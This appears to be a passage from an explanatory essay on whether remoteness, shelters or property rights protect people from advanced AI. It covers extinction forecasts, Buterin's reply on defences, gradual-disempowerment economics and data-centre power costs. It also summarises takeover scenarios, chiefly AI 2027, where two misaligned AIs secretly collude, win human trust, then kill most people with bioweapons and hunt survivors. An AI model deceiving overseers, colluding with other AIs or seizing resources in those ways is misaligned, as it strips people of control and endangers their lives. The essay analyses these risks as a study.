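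This is a good reason to distrust forecasts that were low because participants expected powerful AI to arrive late or never, but it has less bearing on the argument from remoteness. Among the superforecasters who answered the survey, the median forecast of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225 per cent to 1 per cent when they assumed that AGI would arrive by 2070, so most of them still thought extinction very unlikely.

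The Forecasting Research Institute later brought together people who were sceptical about AI risk and people worried about it. Its *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the groups differed by roughly 20 percentage points on the chance of an existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or something comparably bad for humanity's future. They differed less on whether AI would cause a major fall in population, very low well-being or extinction within a thousand years. The sceptics, though they doubted that AI would soon kill everyone, still put the chance of this at 30 per cent, and the worried group put it at 40 per cent.

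### AI 2027 and Buterin's reply

AI 2027, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published in April 2025, includes an ending in which living in a remote place saves nobody. The leading American and Chinese AIs, both misaligned, secretly agree to build a joint successor, Consensus-1, which serves their goals and has no rival. It waits unusually long before turning on people because waiting makes it more certain of success. Meanwhile, it cures most diseases and ends poverty, and most people come to trust it.

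By early 2030 the AI's factories have filled the zones that governments set aside for them. For about three months the AI builds around people, covering prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels. It then decides that the remaining humans are too much of an obstacle and kills most of them with biological weapons. Drones hunt down the few survivors, such as people in bunkers and sailors on submarines.

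Consensus-1 has little reason to fear that people might build a rival. It kills people because they are in the way, then hunts the survivors although they could hardly slow it down. The scenario doesn't explain why it hunts them, but one possible reason is that the search would be easy for an AI with so many drones. The scenario also doesn't mention uncontacted peoples, but by 2035 the AI has turned the Earth's surface into data centres, laboratories and other research facilities, which would leave no forest for them to live in.

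In *My response to AI 2027*, published in July 2025, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, objects that the leading AI in the scenario gains enormous powers while everyone else's defences hardly improve. Yet the same scenario expects cures for cancer and even ageing by 2029. He argues that if the strongest AI can turn forests and fields into factories by 2030, the second-strongest can put sensors, lamps and air filters in people's buildings.

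He gives rough figures for how such defences could combine. Cleaner air might cut the spread of an airborne disease by a factor of 4. Instant testing, so that infected people knew to stay at home, might cut it by a factor of 3, and a modest boost to people's immune systems by 1.5. Together these give

4 × 3 × 1.5 = 18

If each infected person would otherwise have infected 15 others, they would now infect 15/18, or about 0.8. Each round of infections would then be smaller than the last, so the outbreak would die out.

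Buterin accepts that a biological war with an AI would be extremely dangerous. But he argues that an AI in a powerful position has a lot to lose, so a high chance of even partial failure might deter it from attacking.

He lists three conditions for this to work. Local authorities that the AI does not control must run physical security, the AI must be unable to hack everyone's defences at once, and it must not control information so completely that nobody wants to prepare. In AI 2027 the AI has captured governments and the media before it attacks, so at least the last condition fails.

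His defence also needs the second-strongest AI to be willing to protect people. The Chinese AI in the scenario works out what its American rival is doing and makes a deal with it against humanity. A later scenario, AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), gives the leading company two American competitors that are only a month behind. Closer competition makes it less likely that one AI will have overwhelming power, but people gain a defender only if at least one of the competing AIs is on their side.

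Buterin's proposals would most help people who live in modern buildings. The farmers in the valley would probably be among the last to get sensors and filters, and uncontacted peoples would get none. Both groups might benefit if an AI were deterred from attacking the cities, since there would then be no war to spread to the countryside. But they could not deter an AI themselves, because they would have no way to strike back. Defences against disease would also not stop an AI from taking their fields and forests.

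### Shelters built for other disasters

A shelter keeps people alive until a danger passes. Astral Codex Ten notes that people in bunkers or on remote islands would survive the explosions of a nuclear war, and probably any nuclear winter that followed. A community can wait out an epidemic if it has enough food and keeps strangers away. But a misaligned AI that had taken over the world would still be there when the food ran out.

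Some features that make a refuge useful after other disasters could make it a target. A shelter meant to help civilisation recover would contain engineers, technical books, tools and perhaps computers, which survivors would need to build a rival AI one day. A submarine might carry nuclear missiles. An AI that saw no point in searching for the Mashco Piro might try hard to find such a shelter or submarine. An AI could also trace a modern bunker through purchase records, as it could an off-grid household.

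Shelters would be much more useful if the AI failed. People might shut it down partway through a war, and those who had stayed out of the fighting could then come out and rebuild. The AI might also attack too early, kill the people who kept it running, and break down as its chips wore out over the next five to seven years. A household with three years of food in its bunker might not last that long, but a farming community that saved its own seed could if the attack had not reached it or ruined its land.

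## Losing land and energy without an AI takeover

People who never use AI could lose land and energy they depend on, even if no AI seizes these resources and courts, markets and governments all keep working. For example, a company that owns an AI can deprive a farmer of land by offering the landlord more rent.

### Being outbid

In an invented example, a tenant farmer grows crops worth $10,000 a year on ten hectares and pays $400 a hectare in rent, which leaves her $6,000 for seed, tools and living. A company then offers her landlord $1,200 a hectare to put up solar panels for a data centre. That comes to $12,000 a year, which is more than her whole crop is worth, so she can't match the offer from what she grows.

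Nobody has broken a law, and the company's AI may be doing what its owners want. The rent it offers is also modest. At Binder's figure of 40 watts per square metre, a hectare of panels at a sunny site would generate about 3,500 megawatt-hours a year. If the company valued each megawatt-hour at $30, the electricity would be worth about $105,000, and the rent would be little more than 1 per cent of that.

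A farmer who owned the ten hectares could refuse. She would be turning down $12,000 in rent to keep a crop worth $10,000, but nobody could force her to accept as long as the state upheld her title and she could pay her taxes. Those taxes might rise with the offers. Suppose land sells for 20 times its yearly rent, and the state charges owners 1 per cent of the land's value each year:

| Rent that companies offer per hectare | Value of the ten hectares | Yearly tax |
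|---|---|---|
| $400 | $80,000 | $800 |
| $1,200 | $240,000 | $2,400 |
| $5,000 | $1,000,000 | $10,000 |

In the last row the tax takes her whole crop, and she has to sell or lease the land. Governments can prevent this by taxing farmland on what it earns as a farm, as many American states do.

Higher food prices might also help tenants. If solar panels replaced many fields, food would become scarce and the remaining crops would sell for more, so tenants could afford higher rents. But this would happen only if the people who buy food still had money.

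### Who gains when land becomes scarce

*Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment* (Korinek and Stiglitz, 2017) examines what happens when machines can replace workers one for one. Companies can then build as many machine workers as they like, but the supply of land is fixed, so land and other natural resources eventually limit growth. Human wages fall in real terms, and the owners of those resources collect the gains.

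For example, a small invented economy starts with 100 hectares of land and 100 human workers. Its output is the square root of the product of hectares and workers, and each hectare and each worker earns what one more would add to output. Companies then add 300 machines that work as well as people do.

| | 100 people | 100 people and 300 machines |
|---|---|---|
| Total output | 100 | 200 |
| One worker's wage | 0.5 | 0.25 |
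| Rent of one hectare | 0.5 | 1 |
| Hectares that one wage can rent | 1 | 0.25 |
| Income of someone who earns a wage and rents out one hectare | 1 | 1.25 |

The economy doubles, but a landless worker can now rent only a quarter as much land. Someone who owns a hectare is better off. A person who farms her own hectare by hand and sells nothing still grows 1 unit.

Korinek and Stiglitz also consider AIs that have no human owner and that earn and spend their own money. As these AIs multiplied, they would bid up the price of land and energy until ordinary people could not afford enough of either. The human population could shrink even without starvation, because couples who could not afford space for children would have fewer.

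Korinek and Stiglitz suggest two remedies. One is to tax the income from land and share out the proceeds, which does not discourage production because the amount of land is fixed. The other is to stop people from selling their land to AIs, creating a kind of human "reservation". Without such a ban, many people would probably sell, because AIs could offer more than other humans and might be more willing to wait for a return. Because energy gets used up, people would need permanent rights to a regular supply of it.

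Both remedies depend on a government that can enforce them. Korinek and Stiglitz acknowledge that the reservation would fail if superintelligent AIs used their power to cancel people's property rights. A reservation would suit a self-sufficient farming community that already owned its valley, but it would do little for tenants, who have no land to keep.

### If the economy stops needing people

*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, written by the AI researcher Andrew Critch in 2021, describes how production could keep growing until nobody could survive it. In this scenario, companies adopt software that does their managers' jobs, and those that automate fastest win business from the rest. Mining, building and power companies begin trading mainly with one another, and within a few years this "production web" can run without human workers.

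At first people do well, because goods are cheap and workers who lose their jobs get generous retirement packages. Regulators cannot follow what the companies are doing, and the low prices make it hard to prove harm in court. In one version, countries with strict rules have to loosen them or fall behind. By the time people agree that the companies are working against them, nobody can shut the web down without losing the goods everyone depends on. Farmland, drinking water and eventually oxygen run out.

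No single AI in the story plans this. Critch argues that competition could produce the same ending whichever companies automated first, so fixing or shutting down one of them would not help.

Critics reply that companies whose AIs really served their shareholders would spend their profits on what shareholders wanted, including food and breathable air. They conclude that the scenario tacitly assumes misaligned AI. Defenders of the scenario answer that boards might tell their AIs to act too fast for anyone to supervise, even if every board would prefer that all companies slowed down, because a company that slowed down alone would lose to its rivals.

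The critics' reply works better for oxygen than for land. Rich shareholders breathe the same air as everyone else, so they have a reason to protect it, but they could let a remote valley's river run dry and still have water themselves.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies and governments serve people partly because they depend on them. In the United States, about 60 per cent of national income goes to workers, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy. If AIs did the work, most people would lose their wages, and companies would have less reason to make what those people need.

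Kulveit and colleagues distinguish "relative disempowerment", in which people stay comfortable but control a shrinking share of a growing economy, from "absolute disempowerment", in which they struggle to meet basic needs although the economy is rich. In the second case, AIs outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and companies stop maintaining supply chains that mainly serve humans.

Governments could also come to rely on taxes from AI companies, and would then have less need of their citizens' work and consent. The farmer who owns ten hectares can refuse to sell only while her government defends her title. If one AI company paid most of the government's taxes and wanted her valley, officials might find a legal way to make her sell.

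*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes in reply, objects that people would still own the companies. If AIs earned no wages, all income would go to human owners. If they did earn wages, competition between copies might keep those wages very low, and governments could tax them at more than 50%. It is therefore more likely that a few people would end up with nearly all the power. The notes guess that this outcome and a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI are each about ten times as likely as all humans losing power even though developers had solved alignment.

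This is a good reason to doubt that every human would lose control. But the tenant farmer owns no shares in AI companies, and she could still lose her fields, whether the buyer was an AI or a billionaire. She would then depend on tax-funded public support or the new owners' generosity.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios for assuming that technology advances without interruption while people lose power. That assumption needs defending, because if millions of people lost their incomes, unrest or a collapse in sales might slow the building of data centres before AI companies had bought much farmland.

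### When two populations can share one place

Ecologists have long studied when competing species can coexist. *The Ecology of AI Risk* (Geist, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) proposes assessing AI's risks in a similar way and derives three warning indicators from ecological models of populations and ecosystems.

In the textbook model of competition, two species coexist if each limits its own growth more than it limits the other's. Suppose the remote valley can feed 300 people, and AI companies would stop at 100 buildings there for a reason unrelated to the farmers, such as a shortage of cooling water. If each building takes land that fed two people, 100 people can stay. If each takes land that fed four, no one can. The farmers' survival depends on how many buildings the companies want and how much farmland each one takes.

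Two species compete only weakly if they prefer different places. *Pan-Evo*, a paper on the evolution of information, argues that this could apply to humans and machines. Water and oxygen keep people alive but damage machines, and machines can tolerate more extreme temperatures and radiation, so intelligent machines might mainly settle places such as the Moon and Mars. But companies today build their data centres on Earth, where they have power lines, customers and repair crews.

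*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) models a relationship that includes help as well as competition. Each AI system spends some of its activity helping people and the rest copying itself. When many systems fail together, for example because of a shared software fault, people repair some of them. If people mostly repair the helpful systems, those systems can spread faster in the long run, even though helping slows their copying in normal times.

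Even then, the AIs might not help enough. In the version where AI can outgrow humanity without human repairs, people survive in the long run if

f > (b − g/k) / (a + b)

where f is the share of AI activity that helps people, a and b measure how much helpful activity benefits them and selfish activity harms them, g is how fast humanity would grow without AI, and k is how strongly AI affects people once it vastly outnumbers them. With invented values of 0.05 for both a and b, 0.01 for g and 1 for k, the threshold is

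(0.05 − 0.01) / 0.10 = 0.4

If 30 per cent of AI activity helped people, they would benefit from it and still die out.

The result is different if AIs need humans to repair them after failures. In most such cases, a shrinking human population leaves more AIs broken, which reduces the harm they do, and humanity never dies out. When AIs can repair themselves, the outcome may depend on chance. Lo and Zhao ran one simulation 1,000 times from the same starting point, varying only the timing of failures. In 52 per cent of runs, AI activity became helpful enough within ten human generations to keep humanity growing.

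The farmers in the valley would have no part in this bargain, because they don't repair AI systems or choose which ones to restart. They would depend on engineers elsewhere to keep rewarding helpful AIs, and on the help reaching them too. Lo and Zhao warn that the engineers might stop, since checking how AIs behave takes effort while everyone shares the benefit. Their model shows which conditions matter, but nobody has measured its quantities in the real world.

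### What data centres do to their neighbours now

Data centres already compete with households for electricity. The clearest case is PJM, a grid operator that serves nearly a fifth of the US population. It holds auctions to pay power stations to be available in future years. According to Southern Maryland News Net's *Data Center Power Demand Expected to Add Billions in Costs* (2026), the July 2026 auction cost $16.4 billion, and PJM's independent market monitor attributed about $6.3 billion of that to existing and expected data centres. Customers will eventually pay these costs through their bills. Bloomberg's *Data Centers Added $6.5 Billion to Big US Grid’s Power Cost* (2026) reports that data centres accounted for 49 per cent of the $47.2 billion cost of three consecutive auctions since mid-2024.

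High prices should encourage companies to build power stations, but building them takes time. Fortune (2026) reports that only 525 megawatts of new generation won contracts in PJM's July auction, about half as much as six months earlier. PJM secured more than 138,000 megawatts in total.

Data centres are only part of the reason that electricity costs more. *Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates* (2026), a review by the consultancy E3, attributes about half of an earlier jump in PJM's auction prices to growing demand, mainly from data centres, and the rest to causes such as new market rules and power station closures. It also notes that rates can climb steeply where electricity use is falling. A new data centre can lower its neighbours' bills if it pays a large enough share of the grid's fixed costs.

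Estimates of data centres' effect on household power prices are modest. *Data centers had different effects on industrial and household power prices* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes a study by researchers at Harvard and the University of Pennsylvania. They estimated that data centres added between 2020 and 2025 raised residential prices by $1.70 per megawatt-hour in the areas studied, and industrial prices by $5.40. A household that used 10 megawatt-hours a year would pay $17 more per year.

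EconoTimes' *MIT Paper Estimates Data Centers Raised U.S. Residential Power Rates 2.1%* (2026) reports a higher estimate. At the July 2026 average of 18.31 cents per kilowatt-hour, a 2.1 per cent increase would add about $38 a year to the same household's bill.

Those averages don't show how the costs are divided among households. CBS News' *Rising energy costs from AI data centers land hardest on lower income* (2026) describes a study that found that lower-income, rural households bore a disproportionate share. Living in the countryside without a computer therefore doesn't protect someone who buys electricity from the grid, though an off-grid household pays none of these charges.

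Data centres still take up very little of the world's land, but their water use could cause local shortages. Some data centres cool their computers by evaporating water, and if one draws on the same underground supply as a village, the village's wells could run low. This could happen even if the village is self-sufficient, buys no electricity and sells nothing to the data centre.

### The Amish and uncontacted peoples

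The Amish are Christian communities in North America that limit their use of technology. Most travel by horse and buggy and do without grid electricity at home. They numbered about 5,000 in 1900 and roughly 400,000 by the mid-2020s, mainly because they have large families and most of their children remain Amish. They have grown inside one of the world's most technologically advanced societies.

Amish farmers have kept their land largely because they hold legal title to it. They buy it at market prices and pay property tax, using money they earn by selling outsiders food, furniture and building work. But they have also been outbid. Around Lancaster, Pennsylvania, high land prices have pushed many families out of farming and led others to move to cheaper states.

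They have also needed the government to make exceptions. In 1961 tax officials seized three horses from Valentine Byler, an Amish farmer who refused on religious grounds to pay Social Security tax. Four years later Congress exempted self-employed Amish people from the tax.

The Amish show that people can refuse much of a powerful society's technology for generations and still prosper. But they sell to neighbours who want what they make, and they live under a legislature that was willing to grant them a tax exemption. If AI-run workshops made equally good furniture for a tenth of the price, Amish families would find it harder to earn the money for their children's farms. An indifferent AI in charge of the tax office would have no reason to exempt them.

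Uncontacted peoples have neither money nor contact with the courts, so they cannot use the market or the law to defend land they have long lived on. This puts them in a weaker position than the farmer with ten hectares. On Halmahera, companies are mining nickel in the forest of the Hongana Manyawa, a people that avoids outsiders, without having bought the land from them.

On Halmahera, a wealthier society is taking the land of uncontacted people without needing their labour. An indifferent AI may be more dangerous than this case suggests, because some humans do care what happens to them. Campaigners publicise what is happening on the island, and some governments set aside land for uncontacted peoples, although a reserve protects them only if officials keep loggers and miners out. An indifferent AI would protect them only if doing so served some other goal.

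### What misalignment adds

An obedient AI could cause much of this harm by doing its job well. If its owners told it to find cheap land for solar panels, it might identify the tenant farmer's ten hectares, work out that $1,200 a hectare would persuade her landlord, and draw up the lease.

But the AI's owners are people, which limits the harm. They need food, clean air and a tolerable climate, so they have reason to stop before industry ruins all three. Voters can tax them, courts can rule against them, and they can change their minds. If a farmer who owns her land refuses to sell, law-abiding AI owners will have their AI look for land elsewhere.

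An AI's obedience protects the farmer less if the owners want to break the law. The AI could help them bribe the land registry, or help them overthrow the government, in which case the new rulers would decide whether to honor the farmer's title.

An indifferent AI might also start by paying rent, because paying could be easier than fighting while courts and police still had power over it. Once it could ignore them, it would have no reason to respect a farmer's refusal to give up her land, and it would not itself need crops or breathable air. Solving alignment might therefore do little for a tenant farmer, who could lose her fields either way, but it could determine whether a farmer who owns her land gets to keep it.
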